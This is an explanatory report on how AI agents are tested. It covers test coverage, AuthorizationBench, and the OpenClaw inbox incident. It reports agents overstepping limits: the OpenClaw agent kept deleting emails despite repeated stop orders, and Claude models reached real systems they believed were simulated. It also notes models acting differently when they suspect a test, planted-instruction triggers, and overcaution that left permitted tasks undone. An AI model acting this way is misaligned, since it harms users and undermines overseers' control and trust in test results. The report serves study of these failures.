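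### What a rising curve reveals

SafeAudit's developers also increased the number of tests from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off, at a different value in each. They conclude that running more tests gradually gives fuller coverage of the unsafe behaviour.

That conclusion is hard to draw from the uncovered rate, because the rate is a share. If the cases come in random order, 10 of them should have the same rate on average as 100. The rise could mean that the rules happened to work better on the earliest cases. A plot of the number of distinct kinds of failure found so far would be more informative.

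The number of kinds of failure found can only go up, and its expected increase with the next test is the chance that the test reveals a new kind. The slope of the curve therefore measures how much is left to find, weighted by how often further testing would run into it. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of finding a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases run, so a tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist. Suppose she has run 500 cases and found 40 kinds of failure, 15 of them exactly once. The chance that the next case reveals a new kind is about 15/500, or 3%, so another 100 cases should reveal up to three more. If she has found 46 kinds after 2,000 cases, and only two appeared once, the chance is down to about 0.1%.

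Li and colleagues prove that this chance never rises as testing continues if the system and the source of the tests stay the same, but it can fall very slowly. In their records of coding agents, it started at around 15% and was still just below 10% after thousands of sessions. They also construct a worst case in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure is of a new kind. The curve then rises in a straight line however long testing lasts, and fixing one failure doesn't prevent the next.

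A curve that is still rising shows that the tests so far are incomplete, but a flat curve is weaker evidence of completeness, because the generator may have stopped producing new kinds of cases. SafeAudit's 500 cases are variations on 25 patterns, so some levelling off is likely. Its developers tried between 20 and 35 patterns and the rates changed little, but every pattern still had only a few tool calls.

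Some failures need much longer sessions to appear. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks and found that none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarises a long conversation to save space. A tester is unlikely to find that problem with chains of five calls, even after running thousands of them.

### How often users would meet these failures

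GPT-4o-mini's uncovered rate with email was 56%, but this doesn't mean that 56% of users' emails would go wrong. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) explains that, for ordinary software, the Good–Turing calculation can use reports from users to estimate how many users will meet a new defect, and that this estimate errs on the high side. If a machine generates the tests instead, the calculation describes only what that machine tends to produce.

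For example, if one email request in 200 involves two contacts with the same title, and the agent chooses wrongly half the time, it will make this mistake on 0.25% of email requests, even if half the cases in a test suite trigger it. Li and colleagues' correction for oversampling doesn't help, because nobody knows how much cases invented by a language model differ from actual use.

Other methods that search for failures produce similarly high figures. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reworded harmless requests to see whether an agent would do damage. In operating-system tasks, they got Claude 4.5 Haiku to do damage from up to 72.5% of their starting points. In one task, an agent asked to create an account with limited access instead enabled password logins for the whole machine. The search shows that realistic requests can cause such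 failures, and a developer can fix them without knowing how common they are.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a small test without such a search. They gave three agents 12 realistic tasks that could leak data, with no attacker involved. None of the agents completed every task correctly and safely.

### Errors by the judge

The uncovered rate also depends on a language model's judgments of what is safe. SafeAudit's main judge for AgentSafetyBench was 91.5% accurate. When the developers used GPT-4.1 instead, the rate for email fell from 56% to 46%, and SafeAudit's lead over direct generation fell from 25 points to 12. SafeAudit still found more than direct generation in all four environments they checked.

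Model judges can make far more errors in one direction than the other. In one set of responses in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, a model judge wrongly called 112 safe responses unsafe and missed only two unsafe ones. Asking the same judge again may not correct its errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that model judges of τ²-Bench conversations agreed with their own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time, but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2%.

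These errors matter most for safer agents. SafeAudit also tested GPT-5 in five AgentSafetyBench environments, where its uncovered rate averaged 9%. A judge that is wrong 8.5% of the time could produce most of that rate by mistake, if its errors were mainly false alarms that it repeated under every rule.

### Newer models

The main results come from small models that are now old. In the four AgentSafetyBench environments, the average uncovered rate was 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-5. For Claude Haiku, it fell from 59% with version 3.5 to 20% with version 4.5. The benchmark hadn't changed, so most of the original figure probably reflected weak agents. Some newer models did less well, with Gemini 3 Flash averaging 24% across the five environments and the open model Qwen3-32B averaging 39%.

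*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested much more recent models on ordinary office requests, such as approving a payment, and scored the main results with code. Each task comes in two versions, one in which company records permit the action and one in which they forbid it. GPT 6 Astra avoided forbidden actions in 99.1% of runs and Gemini 4 in 98.2%. GPT 6 Astra's caution also led it to leave 15.8% of the permitted tasks incomplete.

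Zhao and Lin then removed the records that showed whether an action was permitted. Six models took the restricted action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records were present and clearly showed it was forbidden. Of the 100 restricted actions taken without the records, 61 came from four privacy tasks. In one of them, the agent needed a running total of the data the company had already sent abroad. Outside those four tasks, the difference shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing information therefore seems to be a serious problem for current models in a few kinds of task and a minor one elsewhere.

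A developer can turn some of these findings into checks on what the tools return, without relying on the agent to recognise unusual cases. If a customer of the online shop wants a refund for "the kettle" and the lookup finds two kettle orders, software can block the refund until the customer chooses one, which takes no staff time. If the shop's record of earlier refunds is unavailable, the software should send the request to an employee who can find out whether there were any, because the customer isn't a reliable source for that.

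## Skill and harness coverage: how much of an agent's instructions and code its tests reach

A check that blocks a refund until the customer chooses between two kettles is ordinary code, and a developer has to test it like any other part of the agent. Benchmarks mostly look only at what an agent does with each task, but developers can also examine how it is built. Many agents work from written instructions, and a large program carries out the model's choices. Both are finite texts, so a tester can mark which parts the tests reached. Programmers have long done this with ordinary software, and they call the result code coverage.

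### What code coverage measures

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs at least once during its tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Suppose the shop's refund tool pays requests of $100 or less and sends larger ones to staff. Together, a $40 test and a $400 test run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. But the tool also accepts a refund of −$40, which would charge the customer, and neither test checks for this.

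A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, point out that low coverage guarantees that large parts of a product go untested, but a high figure shows only that the code ran. To check whether tests would catch a mistake, they recommend mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the program and the developer counts how many make a test fail. If the tool changes "$100 or less" to "less than $100", both of the shop's tests still pass, but a third test at exactly $100 would catch the fault.

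Coverage is also a fairly poor guide to how many real bugs a set of tests will find. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that for tests written by language models, the correlation between coverage and finding real bugs was below 0.5, and typically below 0.2 among tests written by the same model.

### Turning instructions into a checklist

A skill is a file of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets or handling refunds. People share skills publicly, and some have over 100,000 downloads, so users apply them to many tasks their writers never tried.

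*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much of a skill a test exercises. A language model first rewrites each instruction in the skill as a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. People then check the list against the skill, remove background remarks, merge duplicates and split instructions that contain two demands.

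A second language model reads the trajectory and labels each instruction "not covered" if its condition never arose. Otherwise, it labels the instruction "pass" if the agent followed it and "fail" if the agent didn't. Passes and fails both count towards coverage, because either way the run tested the instruction.

Here is how this might work for four instructions in the shop's refund skill, after a test in which a customer reports a broken mug:

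| When... | the agent shall... | In the test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a customer asks for a refund | look up the order first | It looked up the order | Pass |
| a customer reports broken goods | ask for a photo | It paid without asking | Fail |
| the refund tool returns an error | check whether the money moved before retrying | No error occurred | Not covered |
| a customer reports an injury | pass the conversation to staff | Nobody was hurt | Not covered |

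The test reaches two of the four instructions, so coverage is 50%. If the test only checks that the right refund went through, the agent passes, even though it skipped the photo and the test never reached the two instructions that matter most for safety.

### How much of the skills the tests reached

Tan, Huang and Sun applied the method to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that come with 202 skills. The skills contained 4,283 different instructions. Five combinations of agent software and model attempted every task three times.

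| Agent and model | Tasks completed | Instructions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

Average coverage was between about 39% and 46%, and the more capable agents didn't have higher coverage. This makes sense if the tasks largely determine which instructions an agent needs. A task that only involves extracting text from a PDF won't test the instructions for merging PDFs, however good the agent is. Newer models would therefore probably have similar coverage.

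These are averages over single runs, whereas ordinary software testing counts a line as covered if any test in the suite runs it. If different runs reached different instructions, the share that no run reached is smaller than the 54% to 61% that the average run missed. The model that assigned the labels also made mistakes. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with people about whether a run covered an instruction 88.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98.1%. If every disagreement was a covered instruction that the model missed, true coverage would be about 50% to 57%.

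Successful runs covered 50% to 61% of the instructions and failed runs covered 42% to 48%, an average difference of about 10 percentage points. (For some agents, both figures are above the overall average, so Tan and colleagues evidently calculated the averages differently.) A likely reason failed runs covered less is that an agent that goes wrong early never reaches the later instructions. Even successful runs typically left at least 39% of the instructions untested.

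Success was also a poor guide to whether the agent followed the instructions that came up. Agents followed 73.3% of them in successful runs and 69.5% in failed ones, so they ignored about a quarter of the relevant instructions even when they completed the task. Some of those instructions may have been unnecessary. Others may resemble the shop's request for a photo, which makes no difference to the result when the customer is honest.

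### Using the labels to improve skills

After an agent failed tasks, Tan, Huang and Sun rewrote the skills to emphasise instructions it had ignored. On average, 16% of the failed tasks then succeeded. Some would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, but the experiment had no comparison group with unchanged skills to measure how many.

A follow-up paper, *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of how many failed tasks an agent passes just by retrying. GPT-5.5 retried 52 failed SkillsBench tasks with the same skills as before and passed about 7 on average, or 13%. In the earlier study, it passed 31% of its failed tasks when given the emphasised skills, so the emphasis probably helped that model. The two weakest agents passed only 7% and 9% of theirs, which could easily be luck. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different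 skills.

In the follow-up, which also had a proper comparison group, GPT-5.5 revised its skills after each failure, either with or without the coverage labels. It solved 24 of the 52 tasks with the labels and 19 without. When fresh agents reused the final skills, they solved an average of 22 tasks with the skills revised using labels and 17 with the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 9.7 tasks. The labels seem to help, but it isn't clear how much.

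### The code around the model

The harness is the code around the model. It gives the model the customer's message and the list of tools, reads the reply, carries out the tool call and records the result. A sensible decision by the model can still fail in the harness, for example if the model writes an amount as "40 dollars" when the code expects a number.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, and Kimi Code, a programming agent. It focused on the code that depends on the model's output, which makes up about 22% of all lines. The developers' tests ran 44% of those lines on average, ranging from 5% for one research agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

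Xiong and colleagues then took a random sample of 700 conditions in this code, such as "if the reply contains a tool call". The tests fully covered 25.57% of the conditions, meaning they tried every outcome, and tried no outcome of 49.86%. Coverage varied widely with the code's purpose. The tests fully covered 38.18% of conditions in tool-handling code (63 of 165), but 14.29% (14 of 98) in orchestration code, which controls how the agent's work proceeds from step to step.

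Tool calls are easier to test because each tool has a fixed list of arguments, so a developer can write valid and invalid calls. Orchestration code may depend on everything that has happened earlier in a run, and a test has to recreate that history. Error recovery has a similar problem, and only 9 of its 51 conditions are fully covered. In the shop, this code decides what to do when the payment provider reports an error even though the money has moved. The instruction to check before retrying helps little if the harness retries automatically.

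The tests caught 33.6% of planted faults on average. Even in Kimi Code, with 93% of lines covered, they missed 29% of the faults. These figures describe the automated tests stored with each agent's code. Developers may also run their agents on benchmarks, and users run them every day, so some of the code that the tests don't reach has probably run many times. But developers can't tell from a failed task which branch was at fault, and they may overlook a mistake if the task succeeds anyway.

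### Generating the missing tests

To improve coverage, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which finds untested code that depends on the agent's model and has a language model write tests for it. These tests use invented model replies, so they don't need to call the agent's model. An invented reply has to be one that the harness could really receive, so HarnessTester gives the language model guidance on what each part of the harness requires from the others and lets it look up the relevant definitions in the code.

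After two hours on each agent, HarnessTester had raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. In the sample of conditions, full coverage of orchestration rose from 14% to about 42%. HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper appeared.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. Before saving a record of its actions, the agent replaces passwords and other secrets with placeholders, but it missed secrets in a list inside another list. A test of the final result on a website would not reveal this, because the agent could complete the task and still save the password.

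HarnessTester's results on older bugs were less impressive. Xiong and colleagues gave it the locations of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, but no descriptions, and it found only 43 (17%). The best existing tools they tried found two.

### One score for five kinds of coverage

Skills and code are only two of the things a test can cover. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines five other measures, each between 0 and 1:

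- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the tests used.
- Path coverage is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls in the tests, divided by an estimate of how many are possible. Unlike the n-gram measures for TASTE, it counts whole sequences.
- State coverage is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different situations the tests reached and λ is roughly the number a developer expects for that type of agent.
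- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme argument values that the tests tried, such as the smallest and largest refund.
- Model coverage is the share of the language models the agent is meant to run on that the tests used.

We can estimate the number of possible paths with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those nobody has seen. If the tests contain d different paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimate is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Suppose the shop's tests contain 20 different paths, of which eight appeared once and four appeared twice. The estimate is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so path coverage is 20/28, or 0.71.

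The overall score is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five measures multiplied together. Suppose the shop's tests also used all three tools (1.0), reached 60 situations with λ set to 50 (0.70), and tried half the extreme values (0.5). The shop then replaces its language model and doesn't repeat the tests, so it has tested none of the models it now uses. The score is

(1.0 × 0.71 × 0.70 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/5) = 0.

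An ordinary average would be 0.58, which looks fairly good even though nobody has tested the agent in its current form. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean to penalise this kind of imbalance. If the shop repeats its tests on the new model with the same coverage, the last measure becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.76.

A score of zero shows that something is missing but not what, and it stays at zero however much the other four measures improve, so the shop still needs all five. Path coverage can also fall when testing improves. If one more test reveals a new path, there was more left to find than the shop thought, so the estimate rises to 21 + 81/8, or about 31, and path coverage drops from 0.71 to 0.67.

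Bhardwaj suggests that tests with higher coverage should find more faults, but the paper doesn't report coverage scores for its experiments. There is no evidence yet that an agent with a coverage score of 0.76 is safer than one with 0.5.

### Who wrote the list

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated release check that was meant to stop faulty versions of an industrial monitoring system but approved every version for about two weeks. The check used the wrong denominator. It looked for failures only among tests that had produced a result, so a test that never ran could not count against the new version. In one recorded run, it had run neither of its two tests for false alarms and only six of its eight tests for consistency. Jeon fixed the check by taking the expected number of tests from their written definitions and treating a missing result as a failure.

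That repair can't help with cases that nobody thought to test. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. One test with a fatal error and one with a success give 100% coverage, although the program mishandles every recoverable error. Coverage doesn't show the gap because the code for that case doesn't exist. Skills have the same problem. *Evolve Where It Matters* notes that missing guidance can't be labelled because there is no instruction to label.

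As with the list of driving conditions, changing the list of instructions changes the percentage even if the tests stay the same. Suppose the shop's full refund skill has ten instructions and its tests cover six. If the shop deletes two of the untested instructions, coverage rises from 60% to 75%, even though the agent has less guidance. If it instead adds an instruction for customers who write in Spanish, coverage falls to 55%, although the skill has improved. In AgentAssay, changing λ from 50 to 200 lowers the shop's state coverage from 0.70 to 0.26. Bhardwaj acknowledges that developers need test data to set λ.

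Comparing lists from different sources exposes some of the omissions. The list of tools may include one that the skill never mentions, and a sample of real requests would soon include some in Spanish. Labelling which instructions apply requires only a trajectory, so the shop could also label a sample of real conversations and compare them with its tests. If the instruction about payment errors applies in 2% of real conversations but in none of the tests, the shop has found a coverage gap and knows roughly how large it is.

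The harness could detect some gaps while the agent is working. Software can record exactly which branches the tests took, so it can detect when a live conversation takes a new one and hold the refund for a person to review, without anyone having to judge whether two customers' messages are similar. With test suites like those of the ten agents, this rule might stop the agent very often, because those tests missed half of the sampled conditions. The shop could first apply the rule to branches that lead directly to a payment or an address change, and write tests for the harmless branches that come up most.

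## The OpenClaw inbox deletions and AuthorizationBench: actions outside what was tested or allowed

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness (the code around the model) replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. A developer who tests an agent only on small jobs may never see this happen. In February 2026, compaction apparently led an agent to trash or archive hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab.

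### What happened to the inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, on a Mac mini. For weeks she had used it on what she called her toy inbox, where it suggested messages to archive or delete and left the decision to her. She then asked it to check her real inbox too, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Her posts of 23 February, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, include screenshots of what followed.

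The agent announced a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

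Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue asking the agent after the deletions whether it remembered that it was supposed to wait for approval. The agent replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. It said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory file to get explicit approval before acting.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. The agent's reply is poor evidence against this, because her question had just restated the rule. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another user's suggestion that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame. Yue had deleted the ones she could find but didn't know whether she had missed any. The two explanations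 could both be right, since a leftover instruction to be proactive would matter more once the instruction to wait was gone. Krebs on Security (2026) and Fortune (2026) covered the story from the same posts, so the public evidence is one user's account and her screenshots.

### What the toy inbox had tested

The task and the tools were familiar, but the scale was new, which probably changed how the software worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent's context holds 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) and each email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens, so the harness never has to compact, or condense, the conversation. A real inbox of 2,000 emails uses a million tokens, so the harness has to compact the conversation several times.

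A hundred clean runs on the toy inbox would put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for inboxes of that size. Even weeks more of the same testing would not bound the failure rate after compaction. A few runs on a copy of the large inbox would have been far more informative. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident, but professional testers overlook this too. The comparison of 40 safety benchmarks described earlier found none that tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction in this way.

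The way to stop the agent was probably untested too, because an agent that waits for approval gives its user little reason to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents and concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on its model. The same model doing the same task can therefore fail in different ways in different deployments. A benchmark score for OpenClaw's underlying model would not have shown that Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

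Her instruction was a sensible escalation rule, but it existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the agent could delete mail whether or not it followed it. The kind of written profile the World Economic Forum proposes would have required a technical control, such as an account that can read mail but not delete it. The new rule in the agent's memory file is a weaker remedy. It can survive compaction if the harness reloads the file, but it works only if the model follows it.

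Software could also have detected that the job was new. It can count the messages before starting and pause if there are more than in any test. It can also pause the first time it condenses a conversation that includes permission to delete things. Neither check requires judging whether two tasks are similar, so it is easier to write an escalation rule for scale than for most other kinds of novelty.

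### Unauthorized and untested actions

Yue's agent took actions that were unauthorized and, at that scale, untested. An action is unauthorized if the person the agent works for hasn't permitted it. As with the shop's refunds, either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose a developer has tested an agent's archive command on thousands of messages, and it has always filed the right one. If a user asks only for suggestions and the agent archives a newsletter anyway, that action is unauthorized even though the command was well tested. Another user might tell the agent to delete every newsletter in an inbox of 40,000 messages. The agent is then authorized to delete them, but it was never tested on an inbox of more than 500.

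More tests of the archive command can't solve the first user's problem, because her agent already archives messages correctly. It needs to ask her before archiving, or lose access to the command. The second user's permission doesn't make his agent any better at telling newsletters from invoices. A trial on 500 of his messages, with someone checking the results, would help more.

A person who approves a bulk deletion authorizes it, but her approval isn't evidence that the agent selected the right messages unless she looks at the selection. An approval request for an untested action should therefore include something she can check, such as, for a deletion, the number of messages and a random sample of them.

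### How AuthorizationBench tests agents

Most safety benchmarks measure harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, which counts unauthorized actions whether or not they cause harm. The paper's opening example resembles Yue's case. A user named Emily asks for suggestions about her inbox, and the agent archives several threads and deletes a few emails. All of them turn out to be unimportant, so a benchmark that measured only harm would score the run as safe.

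Zhang and colleagues take their standard from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, staying within the scope of the assignment is a basic duty, whatever the outcome. Even if Emily would probably have agreed had the agent asked, an agent that acts first finds out only afterwards whether the user minds, and by then it may have deleted something she wanted.

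To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research. They turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions are unauthorized. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post through the user's account. In one run, it published sensitive code in a forum reply, which it was not allowed to do, and then completed the task by giving the user the correct fix.

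Every task also contains a trigger, something that pushes the agent towards overstepping. Zhang and colleagues identified 14 kinds from the real cases and earlier research. These are some of them:

- The instruction is vague about where to stop.
- An old instruction still seems to apply, although circumstances have changed.
- An urgent item sits next to the one the user asked about.
- The permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.
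- Someone with no authority over the task makes the forbidden action sound reasonable.
- A large amount of ordinary material pushes an early limit out of view, much as in Yue's inbox.

Two of the 14 are malicious. One contains planted text with an instruction to take the forbidden action, and the other contains a forged document that appears to permit it.

The tasks are therefore built to tempt agents into forbidden actions. The forbidden action always works, and the materials are written not to reveal that it is off limits, so the agent has to infer the limit from the request. Every task can also be finished by permitted means. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses anything outside the assignment, but otherwise stays silent.

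### What AuthorizationBench found

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, producing 6,864 trajectories. Agents took an unauthorized action in 1,315 of them (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

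Every task in the benchmark is derived from a known failure and includes a source of pressure, and nobody knows how many everyday tasks are like that. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. The one-in-five figure could also leave out some failures, since it counts only the unauthorized actions listed for each task.

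Across the 24 configurations, task completion did not correlate with staying within limits (r = 0.00). This is fairly weak evidence, because most configurations completed between 93% and 97% of tasks, which leaves little variation to correlate. The individual runs are stronger evidence, since agents overstepped in 19.1% of runs where they completed the task and 19.7% of runs where they didn't. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an agent stays within its authority from the fact that it finishes its tasks.

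Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task, the agent took an unauthorized action at least once in three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an unauthorized action, that figure would have been about 47%. The result is much closer to the 19% expected if each agent either always or never overstepped on a given task, so testers looking for this kind of failure would learn more from new tasks than from repeating old ones.

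Four comparisons help to explain when agents overstep:

| Runs compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious text (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Overstepping does direct harm or doesn't (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or didn't | 14.0% | 21.6% |

More reasoning made little difference overall, but the effect differed between models. At high reasoning effort, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from about 14% in two harnesses to 19% in the third, so a result for one harness is only rough evidence about another.

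Malicious text was less effective than ordinary pressure, perhaps because developers train models to resist planted instructions. A company that tests its agent only against attackers would miss failures under ordinary pressure, which were more common in these tasks.

The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could be due to chance (p = 0.12). If agents don't hold back much more when the stakes are higher, a harmless overstep is a useful warning, because an agent that archives promotions without permission may also archive a letter from a lawyer.

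### Whether asking helps

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped less often, and the association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may not have been the cause, since a generally cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less.

Of the 1,315 runs with an unauthorized action, 313 included a question to the user, but in 214 of those the agent asked only after it had overstepped, too late to prevent it. In the 2,034 runs where the agent asked before any unauthorized action, it later overstepped in 99, or about 5%. That rate is low partly because the group excludes runs in which the agent overstepped without asking first.

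A real user would probably prevent fewer forbidden actions than the simulated user, who always refused them. Yan's participants often approved actions they hadn't requested. Their approval would make those actions authorized, but the actions could still be unwise.

AuthorizationBench also has no penalty for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked about everything could get an excellent score but be tiresome to use. *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that it measures only overreach, and cites other research in which models often refused permitted actions that looked risky. To set an escalation rule, a developer needs to measure both overreach and excessive caution in the same agent.

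The tests were also short, with each run limited to five minutes and 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues didn't test OpenClaw, and one of their three harnesses never condenses a conversation. The benchmark includes a trigger for large amounts of material, but it could easily miss a failure like the one in Yue's inbox.

### What user complaints can and can't show

Complaints describe agents in real use, including long sessions. *Babysitting AI Agents*, the study of user-reported failures mentioned at the start, drew on 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts that described a failure, with 6,623 separate failures between them. These are the categories most relevant to escalation:

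| Complaint | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| It took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked unnecessarily | 81 | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of complaints. They don't show how often agents fail, because the study has no count of the tasks that went well. Its posts came mostly from communities interested in programming or in running models at home, and people choose what to post about. They also have to notice a failure before they can complain about it, so if Emily never checks her archive, her agent's mistake won't appear in this kind of data.

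In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users read short descriptions of failures and reported which ones they had encountered. Ranking the 23 categories by how commonly participants had encountered them gave an order essentially unrelated to their ranking by number of complaints (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical orders). Only 14 to 17 people were asked about each category, so the survey's ranking is rough. Participants also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which suggests that complaints may miss some of the worst ones.

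The complaints are good evidence that all four problems occur, and evaluators can turn them into realistic test cases, as AuthorizationBench did with forum posts. But they don't show whether agents should ask more often. To find that out, someone would have to take a random sample of an agent's actions, including those nobody complained about, and judge which ones the agent should have asked about first.

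### When an agent treats a test as a simulation

A developer could test an agent by giving it a copy of a large mailbox and a working delete command. The result is useful only if the agent would behave the same way in the real mailbox. Language models sometimes write that their surroundings look simulated, and they may then act differently.

Such a belief affects test coverage as language did for the shop's refund agent. Suppose the agent passes 300 tests but treats all of them as simulated, and later treats real conversations as real. The unsampled share of use in the formula for the overall failure rate is then close to 100%, and the tests alone guarantee almost nothing. This is the worst case. The agent probably behaves much the same in both settings most of the time, but the tests can't measure the difference.

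An agent's test results look too good if it is more careful when it suspects a test, and too bad if it is more reckless because nothing seems to be at stake. Such recklessness is still dangerous, because the agent may mistake a real system for a simulation.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this kind of mistake seemed to play a part. Its Claude models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of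 the real internet in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Stronger evidence that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the real internet mostly stopped it. So what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably predict how it will act.

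Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident with small changes, clearly stating what the model was authorized to do affected its behaviour more than making the company's reality more obvious. With further evidence that the company was real, the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two-thirds of replays, almost the same as before. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

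Such statements can lose their effect quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An email assistant is a very different setting, but the result suggests that an instruction can become less effective even without compaction. This is another reason to use software to require approval for irreversible actions.

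### What simulated tests leave uncertain

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. They might well hold back in a real system, but they might also mistake it for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training makes this mistake more likely, because much of it takes place in simulated settings. The company is cautious about applying these results to live use.

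Anthropic also found an ordinary coverage gap. Before releasing the models, it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, but it still regards predicting how a model will behave in deployment as an open research problem. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in everyday work, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

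Simulated tests of office work may not predict how agents behave in a real workplace. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the joint test by the Singapore and Korean safety institutes mentioned earlier, in which some agents also showed signs of recognising a simulation. The two institutes carefully built separate versions of the same tasks, and the results differed enough to suggest that a real workplace could differ from both. On one set of six tasks, the same agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's.

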